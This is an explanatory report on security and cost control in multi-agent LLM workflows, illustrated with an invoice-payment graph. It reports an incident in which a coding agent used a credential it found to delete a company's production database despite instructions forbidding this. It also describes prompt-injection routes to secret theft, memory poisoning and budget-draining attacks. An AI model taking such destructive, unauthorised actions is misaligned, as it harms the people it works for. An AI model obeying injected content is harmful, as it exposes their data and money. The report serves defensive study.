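Many tools check spending after each call, when the money is already gone. Khan's program instead estimates the highest possible cost of the next call and reserves that amount, or refuses the call if the budget can't cover it. After the call, it returns any unused money to the budget.

Khan compared this program with five existing controls on a task that kept retrying, using Claude Sonnet 4 and a cap of $0.02. Only Khan's program kept spending within the cap. Spending exceeded it in all 30 runs with the step limits in LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and with two tools that checked the cost after each call. The 30 runs were nearly identical, so the test demonstrates the mechanism but provides little evidence of how often overspending would occur elsewhere. It also shows that a step limit is a poor substitute for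 a spending limit, because the price of a step varies.

Subagents that share a budget can also overspend it. In another of Khan's tests, three subagents shared 60 units, and each made a call that cost 23. In every trial without a lock, all three checked the balance before any had recorded its spending, so all three went ahead and spent a total of 69. With a lock, only one subagent at a time could check the balance and reserve part of it, and the total never exceeded the cap. But each reservation was 31 units, so only one subagent could run, even though two calls would have cost 46 and fit within the cap.

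An ordinary Python counter with a correct lock prevented overspending as well as Khan's program did. Khan's version uses Rust, whose compiler can require each value to have a single owner. A parent agent must split its budget before giving parts to subagents, and code that gives the same money to two subagents does not compile. The developer therefore can't forget the protection, as long as all model calls go through it.

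The default estimate reserves four to six times the actual cost, which can tie up money on prepaid accounts. A more exact count brings the reserved amount close to the actual cost but adds about one to two seconds per call. The guarantee also fails for reasoning models such as OpenAI's o-series, because providers charge for hidden reasoning that the output limit does not cover. For these models, Khan recommends using the provider's own reasoning limits as the main control.

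### Bounded Autonomy

Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Bounded Autonomy*, combine reservations with a plan for what happens when the budget runs out. A trusted program, the host, controls the task and its money, while the agent remains free to plan within each step. It works as follows:

1. The host fixes a graph of subtasks before the run. Each node has a list of permitted tools, a condition for completion and its own token account. The next node can start only after the host has checked the completed work against the company's records. It receives a short handoff instead of the full conversation, so old text does not accumulate across nodes.
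2. Each node receives a budget once. The host calculates it as 1.02 × max(Ŷ, q), rounded up, where Ŷ is a high estimate of what a node needs, based on harmless runs, and q is the maximum cost of the node's first call. Retrying, restarting or renaming the node does not produce another budget.
3. A gateway handles every model and tool call. It reserves the maximum cost, makes the call, records the actual use and checks the result before releasing it to the agent. Suppose a node has 40,000 tokens left and its next call contains 9,000 tokens and may produce 16,000. The gateway reserves 25,000. If the call uses 10,500, the other 14,500 return to the node's account.
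4. If a node runs out of tokens or gets stuck, the host stops it and may start a recovery. All recoveries in a run share a pool of 10% of the total budget, with at most three attempts. The host first checks which actions took effect, so that it does not repeat a payment, and then builds a new context without the content it has isolated. Nothing can refill the pool or reset the count of attempts.

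The gateway's accounts always satisfy

H = S + P + A_node + A_ordinary + A_recovery

where H is the total budget, S is what the run has spent, P is what the gateway has reserved for calls in progress, and the three A terms are what remains in the nodes' accounts, the general pool and the recovery pool. A call only moves tokens between these accounts, so total spending can't exceed H.

In the invoice graph, the Analyst and the Checker would have to share one node, because the host's graph can't contain cycles. They could still exchange drafts within that node, but all the rounds would share one budget.

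The researchers tested the system on 127 customer-service tasks from τ²-bench, with Qwen3.8-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The comparison agent had the same task graph but none of the budget controls. Without attacks, both agents completed 76% of tasks with Qwen. With DeepSeek, Bounded Autonomy completed 86% and the comparison agent 83%. Total token use differed by less than 2%. These are the Qwen results for each attack at its highest strength:

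| Attack | Tokens without the defence | Tokens with it | Change in tasks completed |
| :- | -: | -: | -: |
| Up to four 128 KiB texts that stay in the context | 275,000 | 213,000 | −14 points |
| One tool output with 512 KiB of added text | 913,000 | 211,000 | −3 points |
| Up to four false timeouts | 218,000 | 207,000 | +5 points |

The defence worked best against oversized outputs. The test of provoked errors was weak because four timeouts raised the unprotected agent's token use only about a fifth above the normal 179,000. Token use followed the same pattern with DeepSeek. The attacks were also fixed in advance, so the results do not show how well the system preserves useful work against an attacker who studies its budgets.

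The limit on spending holds only if the host and gateway are secure, the agent has no other way to call a model, and the provider enforces the output limit and reports usage accurately. Hidden reasoning that isn't counted toward the output limit would also break the guarantee. The host also needs reliable records to decide when a node is complete. A company has these for orders and payments, but an open-ended research task may have nothing comparable.

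### Can an attacker use the cap to stop work?

A hard cap stops a run no matter who wasted the money, so an attacker who can't create an unlimited bill may still use up the budget and prevent the task from finishing. In the Bounded Autonomy tests, the system completed 21–31% of tasks under the three attacks without the recovery pool and 55–64% with it. But it completed only 43% under the strongest attack with persistent text, compared with 57% for the agent without budget controls.

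A cap can also interrupt work when nobody is attacking. Zhang and colleagues gave 24 long tasks to an agent running Mistral Small 4. It completed 13 under a fixed cap of $0.10, and 22 when the budget could rise to $0.13 and then $0.16 after the host verified progress. The second policy had a higher ceiling, so the experiment doesn't show whether a fixed cap of $0.16 would have done as well. The second policy's advantage under attack is that the agent can't raise its budget just by reporting progress.

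Removing the cap would let the attacker keep raising the bill. How much work the attacker can stop depends on what the cap covers. If all invoices share one monthly budget, a single hostile supplier could use it up and stop every payment. With a budget for each invoice, the supplier stops only its own invoice, which the program can send to a person.

An attacker can still use up whatever the cap allows. Zhou and colleagues found that their attack usually still worked under tight limits on tokens and tool calls, though each request cost less. A supplier who sends 1,000 hostile invoices could use up 1,000 budgets, so the company also needs a limit for each supplier. The three-round limit described earlier already limits each invoice to seven model calls. If the program also limits `text` to 10,000 tokens and everything else in each call, including the output, to 5,000, one invoice can use at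 most 105,000 tokens.

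## Wiring errors and misplaced approvals

A wiring error is a fault in how a graph joins its nodes. Each node does its own job, but the edges, shared state or approval steps combine the results wrongly. For example, a run can pay the wrong account while staying within its budget. The effect can resemble a hijacked run, even though nobody has attacked the system.

### Three ways to miswire the invoice graph

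Suppose the developer speeds up the invoice graph by splitting the Checker into two nodes that run in parallel. One compares the account with the supplier register, and the other compares the amount with the purchase order. Both write to `verdict`. If an invoice has a false account but a correct amount, one node writes "doubtful" and the other writes "clear". Depending on the framework, the run stops with an error or silently keeps one value. If it keeps "clear", the invoice goes to the Payer. With a reducer that always kept the stricter verdict, a doubtful verdict from the first round would block the invoice even after the Analyst had corrected it. It is safer to give each check its own field and have the router require both to be clear.

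A route to the wrong node can come from one forgotten line:

```python
g.add_edge("checker", "payer")     # left over from an early draft
g.add_conditional_edges("checker", route, ["analyst", "payer"])
```

When the Checker finds an invoice doubtful, LangGraph follows both the router, which sends the invoice back to the Analyst, and the leftover edge, which starts the Payer. The Payer then asks a person to approve the invoice without mentioning that the Checker has just rejected it.

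An approval can also come too early. The developer might move the pause to a node between the Reader and the Analyst so that an employee can approve all the day's invoices each morning. At that point `amount` and `account` are still empty. The employee approves the document, the Analyst fills in both fields, and the Payer makes the payment although nobody has seen the amount or the account.

### What the bug reports contain

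Chen and colleagues collected 861 reports from the public bug trackers of 13 agent frameworks and classed 783 of them as workflow bugs, their term for wiring errors. They excluded faults in configuration, the environment or the quality of the model's answers, so the count does not show how often wiring is to blame when an agent fails. They sorted the bugs into six categories:

| Category | Example in the invoice graph |
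| :- | :- |
| Stalled and runaway workflows | The Payer waits for a node that nothing ever starts |
| Broken data handoffs | The Analyst writes the amount as text, but the Payer needs a number |
| Misrouted dispatch | A leftover edge sends doubtful invoices to the Payer |
| Corrupted shared state | Two parallel checks overwrite each other's verdict |
| Unwired subflows | A nested graph for converting currencies never receives the currency |
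| Role and interrupt violations | A person has to approve before there is an amount to check |

The researchers drew these six categories from only 31 reports, which they chose for the popularity and diversity of the discussion around them. A fault that few people discussed may not fit any of the categories.

About a quarter of the bugs are visible in the graph's shape, such as an edge to a node that does not exist. The rest depend on how the steps behave. For example, a diagram of the two parallel checks looks the same whether or not `verdict` has a suitable reducer, so a reviewer who sees only the diagram would miss the fault.

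### How APSIS finds them

APSIS, the researchers' tool, uses static analysis. It reads the graph object that the framework has built and translates it into a list of facts, such as which node writes to which field. Labels record behaviour that the shape does not show, including each field's reducer, which inputs a step requires and what role it has. The tool then compares the facts with 12 fault patterns. This is the main pattern for a lost parallel write:

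fire(c) ⇐ chan(c), reducer(c, lastValue), concurrentW(c)

This APSIS pattern reports a field if two concurrent nodes write to it and a new write replaces the old one. APSIS treats two nodes as concurrent if no path leads from either to the other. In the invoice graph, a doubtful invoice returns to the Analyst, which starts both checks again, so a path leads from each check to the other and the checks don't count as concurrent. The pattern as published would therefore miss the lost verdict, although it would catch the same fault in a graph without the loop.

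Chen and colleagues tested APSIS on 135 faulty workflows from their collection and the repaired version of each. The tool found 84% of the faults, and 91% of its warnings were correct. It also flagged 8% of the repaired versions. Without the patterns that use behaviour, it found only half of the faults. The frameworks' own checks found none. Three language models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, found 77–88% of the faults but also flagged 49–67% of the repaired versions.

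The 91% depends on half of the test workflows being faulty. If only one workflow in ten had a fault, nearly half of the warnings would be false at the same detection rates. The test faults also came from the same collection as the 31 reports behind the categories, which may favour the tool.

APSIS's results on other people's code are stronger evidence. It found 36 previously unknown bugs in more than 40 active open-source projects, and maintainers had fixed 33 and confirmed the other three. At least 18 concern shared state. An example program from NVIDIA summarised documents in parallel and wrote the summaries to a field with no reducer, so it worked on small batches and failed on larger ones. Another project joined parallel branches with separate edges instead of a barrier that waits for all of them, so the next node ran twice. If that node were the Payer, it could request the same payment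 twice.

APSIS can't detect a model's bad decision in a correctly wired graph. For example, the Checker can write "clear" for a false account while every edge and reducer works as designed. APSIS also needs the graph to exist before the run. When it can't determine where an edge leads, it treats the edge as unsafe, which could produce many warnings for an orchestrator that chooses its own next steps.

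### Where an approval belongs

Human approval is also a step in the graph, and its position determines what it protects. Every path to the sink must pass through it, and no later node may change the approved data. The original invoice graph meets both conditions because the pause is inside the Payer, directly before the payment. LangChain also lets developers put the pause inside a tool, so it applies no matter which node calls the tool.

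The published APSIS patterns for approvals cover only graphs made in visual editors. They match a pause with no agent before it, or two pauses in a row with no router between them. They would not flag the early approval in the invoice example, both because the developer wrote that graph in code and because the Reader runs before the pause.

The approver also needs enough information to find a mistake, because few employees can recognise a false account number by sight. The Payer should show the supplier's name and the account in the register next to the account on the invoice. Ordinary code should fetch these details, since a summary written by a model is less reliable because hostile text may have influenced it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that Google DeepMind anticipates attacks that use harmless-looking summaries to exploit reviewers'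 trust in automation.

According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), most approval prompts in production show only a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) links 31 of 290 reports about agents and files to prompts that did not explain an action's effects. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it lets the script do anything. In 80 of the reports, the agent's actions were approved automatically.

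### What happens when the run resumes

LangGraph restarts a paused node from its first line, so a Payer that reserved the money before asking for approval would reserve it twice. The restart can also attach an answer to the wrong question, because LangGraph matches answers to pauses by their order within the node. Suppose the Payer first asks whether to accept an unknown account, then whether to pay. While the run waits for the first answer, a colleague adds the account to the register. The employee accepts the account, but the restarted node skips the first question because the account is now known. It then treats the employee's "yes" to the account as approval to pay.

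The original invoice code has another fault of this kind. It checks `if approved:`, and Python treats any non-empty text as true, so the Payer would send the money even if the approval form returned "reject". Recent versions of LangGraph can check the answer, but only if the developer specifies its type. A broad error handler around the pause can also disable the pause, because LangGraph pauses by raising an exception, which the handler would catch.

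The answer must also reach the right run. LangGraph identifies a paused run by a thread ID. In one bug that APSIS found, the program stored this ID in the same place for different runs, so an approval could resume the wrong one. A run may also resume days later, when the facts have changed. LangChain advises developers to read outside data again after a long pause. For the Payer, this means checking the register again just before paying.

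### Why many requests weaken approval

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. During each tester's coding session, one permission prompt was altered to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while an automated classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these two rates come from different people, and fatigue may not explain the entire decline.

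Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most prompts with its classifier, and the testers had less to lose in a test environment than on their own projects. But Anthropic's usage data are consistent with the figures. Users approve 97% of permission prompts, though most of the commands are probably safe. They reject 39% of Claude's plans, perhaps because a plan is easier to judge than a command, or because they disagree with plans for reasons other than safety. Anthropic still recommends personal review for high-stakes changes to production systems.

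Developers who review code carefully may still approve an agent's actions without looking closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. The rate was higher among developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents (70%) than among those who did not (43%), and the gap remained after adjustment for how much they used agents. Developers who inspected the exact changes to the code were less likely to approve four types of action without close review, including destructive commands. The survey relies on self-reports and cannot show that inspecting changes made developers more careful.

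Asking a reviewer to approve fewer actions can therefore stop more of the dangerous ones. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion by modeling a reviewer who tires, without testing human subjects. Anthropic's rates can illustrate it. If a system asks about every action, a tired reviewer might reject 5% of the dangerous ones. If it asks only about the riskiest actions, which include 70% of the dangerous ones, and a fresh reviewer rejects 17% of those, it stops about 12% of all dangerous actions. Both results are poor, so a payment should not depend on approval alone.

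Letting users write rules in advance to reduce the number of prompts may weaken protection against unauthorised actions. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. The rules participants wrote blocked fewer unauthorised actions than approval of each action or automated review did. Based on their own interviews and survey, Salerno and colleagues also warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so a program should not treat it as a lasting preference.

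In the invoice graph, the code that checks accounts against the register could also approve small invoices that match a purchase order, so that a person sees only the rest. A fraudster who learned the size limit could stay below it, but the money would still go to an account already in the register.

### The deleted production database

Jer Crane, founder of the car rental software company PocketOS, first reported in a post on X that a Cursor agent had deleted the company's database. Leib (2026), in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*, dates the post to 25 April. According to Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, the agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in a test environment when it encountered a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting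 provider. It used an access token it found in an unrelated file and deleted the production data with one call, which took nine seconds.

**Excess permission.** Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete production data. Crane writes that Railway had no narrower tokens. Abdelwahab, giving Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, lists tokens limited to one workspace, project or environment, but concedes that Railway did not make the right choice obvious. These limits restrict where a token works, but not which operations it allows. A token limited to the test environment would have protected the production data, but one for managing production domains might still have allowed its deletion.

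**Missing confirmation.** Railway's API deleted the volume immediately, while its website allowed 48 hours to undo the same action. Railway has since added the delay to the API. It would have let Crane reverse the deletion, though not prevent it. A confirmation that the caller can supply would have been weaker, because the agent could have confirmed the deletion itself. Crane therefore calls for approval through a separate channel, such as a text message. The post does not mention whether Cursor was set to ask before running commands.

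The agent's instructions prohibited destructive actions that the user had not requested. In its later "confession", the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. This is weak evidence of why the agent acted, because a model can produce a plausible explanation whatever the actual cause.

The loss was also smaller than it first appeared. Crane restored a three-month-old backup, but Railway later recovered all the data. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable, and Railway keeps copies at another site.

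Chen and colleagues use this incident to argue for checking workflows before they run, but APSIS would probably not have prevented it. The agent found the token and composed the call during the run, so APSIS would have had no edge to the deletion to inspect beforehand.

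## Security holes in the orchestration software

Attackers can break into LangGraph, Langflow and similar frameworks as they would any other server software, without having to deceive a model. A prompt injection can misuse only the tools and data that the deceived model can reach, but an attacker who breaks into the server controls the program that runs every node, along with its keys, saved state and connections. In the invoice graph, the Payer's function is in the same program as the Reader's, so hostile code there could call `bank.pay` directly, without a person's approval.

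Labels, spending caps and approvals give little protection if an intruder controls the program that enforces them. According to the security company Check Point, a compromised LangGraph server gives the intruder keys for language models, customer data, credentials for customer-management systems, conversation history and access to the internal network.

### The LangGraph checkpoint flaws

*From SQLi to RCE* (Porat, 2026), Check Point's report of 11 June, describes three flaws in the part of LangGraph that stores checkpoints. Each has a CVE number, the standard public identifier for a software flaw.

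CVE-2025-67644 is an SQL injection vulnerability in LangGraph's SQLite checkpoint store. Applications can search checkpoints by fields such as a user's ID. LangGraph passed the field values to the database safely but inserted the field names directly into the query, so an attacker who controlled a field name could change the query.

CVE-2026-28277 is a flaw in how LangGraph loads checkpoints, which can contain Python objects as well as text and numbers. To rebuild an object, LangGraph called whichever Python function the saved data specified, without checking that it was safe. Anyone who controlled the saved data could therefore run commands on the server.

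Porat combined the two flaws. The rewritten query returns a made-up checkpoint, and LangGraph runs the attacker's code when it loads that checkpoint. The attacker never has to change the database, because the checkpoint exists only in the query's result. The maintainers' advisory, reproduced in GCVE's *LangGraph checkpoint loading has unsafe msgpack deserialization* (2026), describes the loading flaw as dangerous only once an attacker can write to the store, which Porat's method did not require. But the maintainers had fixed the SQLite flaw three months before they published this advisory, so the method no longer worked against anyone who had updated.

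The third flaw, CVE-2026-27022, is a similar query injection in the store for Redis, another database. Porat demonstrates code execution only with SQLite.

| Flaw | Cause | Fixed in | Date of fix |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| CVE-2025-67644 | Unsafe queries to SQLite | langgraph-checkpoint-sqlite 3.0.1 | 10 December 2025 |
| CVE-2026-27022 | Unsafe queries to Redis | langgraph-checkpoint-redis 1.0.2 | 20 February 2026 |
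| CVE-2026-28277 | Unsafe loading of checkpoints | langgraph 1.0.10, langgraph-checkpoint 4.0.1 | 5 March 2026 |

The query attacks work only if a company hosts LangGraph itself, keeps checkpoints in SQLite or Redis, and lets users supply the filter for searching a run's history. The invoice program offers no such search, but it would become vulnerable if the developer added a page where suppliers look up past invoices and passed their filters unchecked to an old version of LangGraph. LangChain's managed service, LangSmith Deployment, uses PostgreSQL and is not vulnerable. The maintainers knew of no attacks that used the loading flaw. In MITRE's *CVE-2026-28277* (2026), the US cybersecurity agency CISA also lists no exploitation, but rates the technical impact as total.

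The fix for the loading flaw is incomplete unless the developer turns on strict mode. By default, the updated version still rebuilds any type of object and only logs a warning about unfamiliar ones. In strict mode, it rebuilds only a short list of safe types and the types declared in the graph's state. The invoice graph's state contains only text, numbers, a list of notes and a true-or-false value, so it should work in strict mode. Some checkpoint stores don't support generating the list of allowed types automatically, so their users have to write it by hand.

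### From a model's reply to the server's secrets

Porat had earlier found a flaw in LangChain's core library that an attacker could exploit through a model. The security company Cyata (2025) published the account in December. LangChain converts messages and other objects into a storable form and labels them with a reserved marker, but it did not check whether ordinary data contained the same marker. When LangChain loaded such data again, it treated the data as one of its own objects and built whatever the data described.

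In the attack that worries Porat most, a prompt injection makes a model put the marker in one of the extra fields of its reply. LangChain then saves and reloads the reply during normal work, such as streaming events to a log. The resulting object can contain secrets from the server's environment variables, where operators often keep API keys. Some objects also send a network request when the program creates them, so the attacker can receive a secret without seeing the model's answer.

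This flaw, CVE-2025-68664, links the two kinds of attack because an attacker first manipulates the model and then exploits unsafe loading, a long-known programming fault. The attack works even if the model has no tools, and it involves no suspicious tool call, so a gateway that checks tool calls would miss the theft. Model output is therefore untrusted input for the framework as well as for the next node.

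GCVE's *LangChain serialization injection vulnerability enables secret extraction in dumps/loads APIs* (2025) lists 12 affected uses and identifies fields in model replies as the most common attack route. Versions 0.3.81 and 1.2.5 mark ordinary data correctly, restrict which objects the program can build and no longer load secrets by default. Porat did not find a direct way to run arbitrary code, but warned that code could run if an application later used a template loaded this way.

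After the first fix, older parts of LangChain still accepted too many types of object, according to Corgea's *LangChain vulnerable to unsafe deserialization of attacker-controlled objects*. OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, says that applications that reduce each request to plain text before calling LangChain are unlikely to be affected by this later flaw. Microsoft's *Case study securing AI application supply chains* (2026) uses CVE-2025-68664 to argue that protecting prompts covers only one layer of risk, and that frameworks need equal attention.

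### Langflow in 2026

Langflow is an open-source tool for building agents by connecting boxes on a screen. Each box is a node whose definition can contain Python code. Because the server is designed to run this code, one missing check on who supplied it can give an outsider control of the server.

CVE-2026-33017 was a flaw in Langflow, which lets users publish flows, its name for graphs, that visitors can run without an account. According to The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaw CVE-2026-33017 Triggers Attacks within 20 Hours of Disclosure* (2026), the public endpoint for these flows also accepted a new definition from the visitor and ran any Python code in it. Aviral Srivastava, who reported the flaw in February, pointed out that requiring a login would break public flows, so the server had to stop accepting definitions from visitors instead.

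Langflow published its advisory on 17 March. Techzine's *Langflow RCE flaw exploited within hours, CISA warns* (2026), citing the security firm Sysdig, reports that attackers began scanning for vulnerable servers about 20 hours later. Within about four more hours, they were collecting databases and files that hold keys. Nobody had published a working attack, so they probably built one from the advisory. CISA added the flaw to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities on 25 March.

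Attackers have also exploited CVE-2025-34291, a flaw in Langflow that lets an outsider take over the server. Langflow released a fix in December 2025, but CSA Singapore's *Critical Vulnerability in Langflow* (2026), a government alert, warned of active attacks on 29 May 2026.

Exploiting CVE-2026-55255 requires an account. Before Langflow 1.9.2, a user could run another user's flow by supplying its ID, because the server did not check who owned it. The flow ran with the owner's credentials. Help Net Security's *Attackers using Langflow flaw for credential harvesting (CVE-2026-55255)* (2026) reports that Sysdig first saw an attack on 25 June and that CISA listed the flaw on 7 July. After hijacking the flows, the attacker also sent them a prompt asking for their API keys.

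By late August 2026, attackers were exploiting CVE-2026-0768, a Langflow flaw that had been public since January. It lets anyone run code with full control of the system on releases up to 1.4.2. SecurityWeek's *Hackers Start Exploiting Critical Langflow Vulnerability* (2026) reports more than 360 attempts, many seeking keys and passwords, against decoy servers run by the firm VulnCheck. VulnCheck knew of one exploited Langflow flaw before 2026 and counted 11 more during the year. It also recorded over 15,000 successful attacks through three of the flaws, but the number of victims may be much smaller because attackers can hit the same server repeatedly and some targets may be decoys.

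On 28 October, IBM, which handles Langflow's vulnerability reports, disclosed four more flaws. The Hacker News' *Critical Langflow Flaws Could Let Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code on Servers* (2026) describes them:

| Flaw | Severity (out of 10) | Account needed | What an attacker could do |
| :- | -: | :- | :- |
| CVE-2026-93680 | 9.8 | No | Bypass security restrictions |
| CVE-2026-110186 | 9.8 | No | Run arbitrary code |
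| CVE-2026-110193 | 8.8 | Yes, with few rights | Make the built-in AI assistant produce code that runs system commands |
| CVE-2026-110192 | 6.5 | Yes | Obtain sensitive information from poorly protected credentials |

All releases from 1.0.0 to 1.12.8 have these flaws, and the only fix is version 1.13.0, released on 22 October. A public testing tool already uses CVE-2026-93680 to list the tools a server offers, but the testing tool does not run code. Neither critical flaw was in CISA's catalogue on 30 October, although six other Langflow flaws were. In *Langflow*, Cornelißen (2026) reported no known attacks as of 3 November, but this is little reassurance because the reports of attacks through CVE-2026-0768 came seven months after its disclosure.

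### Old flaws or a new weakness?

Most of these faults are common web flaws, such as SQL injection, missing login checks and unsafe loading of saved objects. All three predate AI agents and have standard remedies. LangChain released the SQLite fix three weeks after Porat reported the flaw. The known attacks hit Langflow servers, mostly through missing checks on who could run code, and none used a LangGraph checkpoint. An up-to-date Langflow server would have resisted the attacks reported in May and August.

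In March, however, ordinary patching was barely fast enough. When the attacks on CVE-2026-33017 began, the fix was available only in a development version, which many companies would hesitate to install on a working server.

The other reading is that saved agent state is a structural weakness. The best evidence is a LangGraph flaw from November 2025, described in OSV's *LangGraph Checkpoint affected by RCE in "json" mode of JsonPlusSerializer* (2025). If an application saved untrusted data in a checkpoint, LangGraph could, under certain conditions, run code specified by that data when it loaded the checkpoint. The attacker needed no access to the database, because the application itself wrote the data. Agents routinely save outside data, and the invoice graph does so with every email, although it stores `text` as a plain string, which is safer than a field that can hold structured data.

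Similar flaws keep appearing in the same components. LangGraph's checkpoint packages had at least seven between October 2025 and June 2026, three in how they build queries and four in how they load data. Besides those already described, GitLab's *CVE-2025-64104* (2025) records an SQL injection in a related SQLite store, six weeks before the fix for the one in Porat's report. OSV's *LangGraph* (2026) covers unsafe loading from an optional cache. GitLab's *CVE-2026-48775* (2026) covers another loading flaw, published two weeks after Porat's report. Developers want a resumed run to get back the same objects, and every format that can rebuild them is another place for a mistake. The maintainers say, however, that three of the four loading flaws matter only if an attacker can already write to the store or the cache.

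Even with safe loading, an intruder with access to the database could edit `account` in a paused run. The new number would be valid data, so no patch to the loader would reject it. Websites have the same problem with saved orders, but a paused agent may act on the altered value days later, using the company's bank credentials. Although the first reading better explains the attacks of 2026, the second explains why updates alone are not enough.

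### Limiting the damage

Every endpoint should require a login unless it is meant to be public, and should check what each user is allowed to do. Before version 1.13, Langflow by default logged visitors in as administrators without asking for a password. IBM's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Langflow OSS PythonREPLComponent via Builtins Injection* explains how this default let people with no account exploit a code-execution flaw. Access rules also have to apply at every relevant endpoint. IBM's *Langflow is vulnerable to remote code execution due to authorization policy bypass* describes a setting that allowed only administrators to add code. One endpoint enforced the setting, but another accepted the same code from any logged-in user.

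Developers can protect checkpoints by using strict mode, saving only plain data and allowing only the graph's own program to write to the store. The program could also attach a cryptographic code to each checkpoint and reject any checkpoint that has changed. This would detect changes made by an intruder who can edit only the database, but an intruder who controls the server could use its key to generate a valid code for an altered checkpoint.

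Isolation limits how far a break-in spreads. Sysdig advises operators to keep Langflow off the public internet and to monitor outgoing traffic. A service with many customers can also run each customer's work in a separate sandbox. That would contain an intruder who runs code in one sandbox, but it would not stop attacks through CVE-2026-55255, because there the platform itself ran the victim's flow as usual.

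Keys need to be kept separate from the graph's server. The company could move the Payer to another machine that holds the only bank credential, checks each account against the supplier register and asks the approver directly. An intruder on the graph's server could then request a payment but not make one. Encrypting keys on the graph's server protects them less, because the program has to be able to decrypt them. IBM's *Langflow is affected by weaknesses in secret handling and sensitive configuration access* reports that Langflow created some of its encryption keys with a random number generator unsuitable for security. After a break-in, the company has to replace every key the server could read, because a software update does not cancel stolen keys.

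## How the risks are catalogued

A risk catalogue gives shared names to the ways a system can fail. A developer can use it as a checklist, and an outside tester can report a problem in terms that the developer's customers also understand. Catalogues differ in what they count as one entry, so the same attack, such as a poisoned invoice, can appear under several names.

### What one entry describes

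| Kind of catalogue | Example | One entry is | Main use |
| :- | :- | :- | :- |
| List of top risks | OWASP's Top 10 lists | A broad danger, such as memory poisoning | Deciding what to work on first |
| List of attacker techniques | MITRE ATLAS | Something an attacker does | Planning tests and describing attacks |
| Threat-modelling method | The Cloud Security Alliance's MAESTRO | A layer of the system to examine | Finding threats in one design |
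| Record of software flaws | CVE and CWE | One flaw in one product (CVE) or a type of weakness (CWE) | Patching and preventing flaws |

*Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) uses OWASP's risks as broad headings and traces them to the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), MITRE's taxonomy of underlying software faults. The LangGraph flaw CVE-2025-67644, for example, is a case of CWE-89, SQL injection. A wiring mistake in a company's private graph normally gets no CVE number, because nobody else runs that graph or needs the patch.

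### OWASP's list for agents

OWASP (2025) released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, after work with more than 100 experts. The last column below shows the incidents that Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, gave as examples at the launch:

| Entry | Example in an invoice system | Incident |
| :- | :- | :- |
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Hidden text makes the Analyst report another account | EchoLeak |
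| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The Checker uses its register lookup to collect every supplier's details | Amazon Q |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The Reader inherits the Payer's bank credential | None |
| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | An outside tool for reading PDFs is hostile | GitHub MCP exploit |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The Reader runs a script attached to an invoice | AutoGPT |
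| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | The Analyst saves a false note that a supplier has changed banks | Gemini memory attack |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | An intruder forges the Checker's verdict | None |
| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One false account number spoils many payments | None |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | An employee approves a payment because an agent reported that it was safe | None |
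| ASI10 Rogue Agents | An orchestrator invents an invoice and has it paid | Replit |

Sotiropoulos and colleagues call these risks "the lived experience of the first generation of agentic adopters", but they name an incident for only six of the ten. The four without one include ASI07 and ASI08, the entries most specific to multi-agent systems.

*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a set of slides from January, explains how each risk works. Memory and context poisoning covers false content in both the current context and lasting memory. In the Gemini case, planted text still influenced the model's answers weeks later. For insecure communication, Sotiropoulos describes an attacker who registers a fake agent by copying a real one's description, so that other agents send it their instructions. In the example of a cascading failure, which involves no attacker, an intrusion-detection agent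 mistakes ordinary traffic for an attack, and other agents respond by shutting down parts of the network.

The slides also recommend which entries to concentrate on for each type of system. For a company's internal system of several agents, these are ASI03, ASI06, ASI07, ASI08 and ASI10. The invoice graph fits this type, but its developer should also read ASI09, because the example there is a finance employee who approves a fraudulent supplier payment. In that example, a poisoned memory entry led an agent to report that it had verified the policy requirements.

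None of the ten entries has runaway cost as its main subject. For that, a developer needs OWASP's other list.

### What became of Unbounded Consumption

In August 2026, OWASP (2026) published a new edition of its Top 10 for LLM Applications. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026) explains that this list covers a model as a component of an application, while the agentic list covers a model that acts through tools and memory. The two lists refer to each other, and neither alone covers every risk.

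Unbounded Consumption rose from tenth place to sixth. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* defines it as excessive and uncontrolled use of a model that lets attackers disrupt a service, cause unsustainable costs or copy the model. The new edition puts less weight on disruption and more on cost asymmetry, in which an attacker spends little to make the victim spend a lot. According to Citadelo's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), the entry now also covers agents that turn one request into many operations, and it recommends spending caps and circuit breakers (automatic stops) on recursion and loops. The definition fits denial of wallet better than an accidental loop, which has no attacker, but the recommended limits would stop both.

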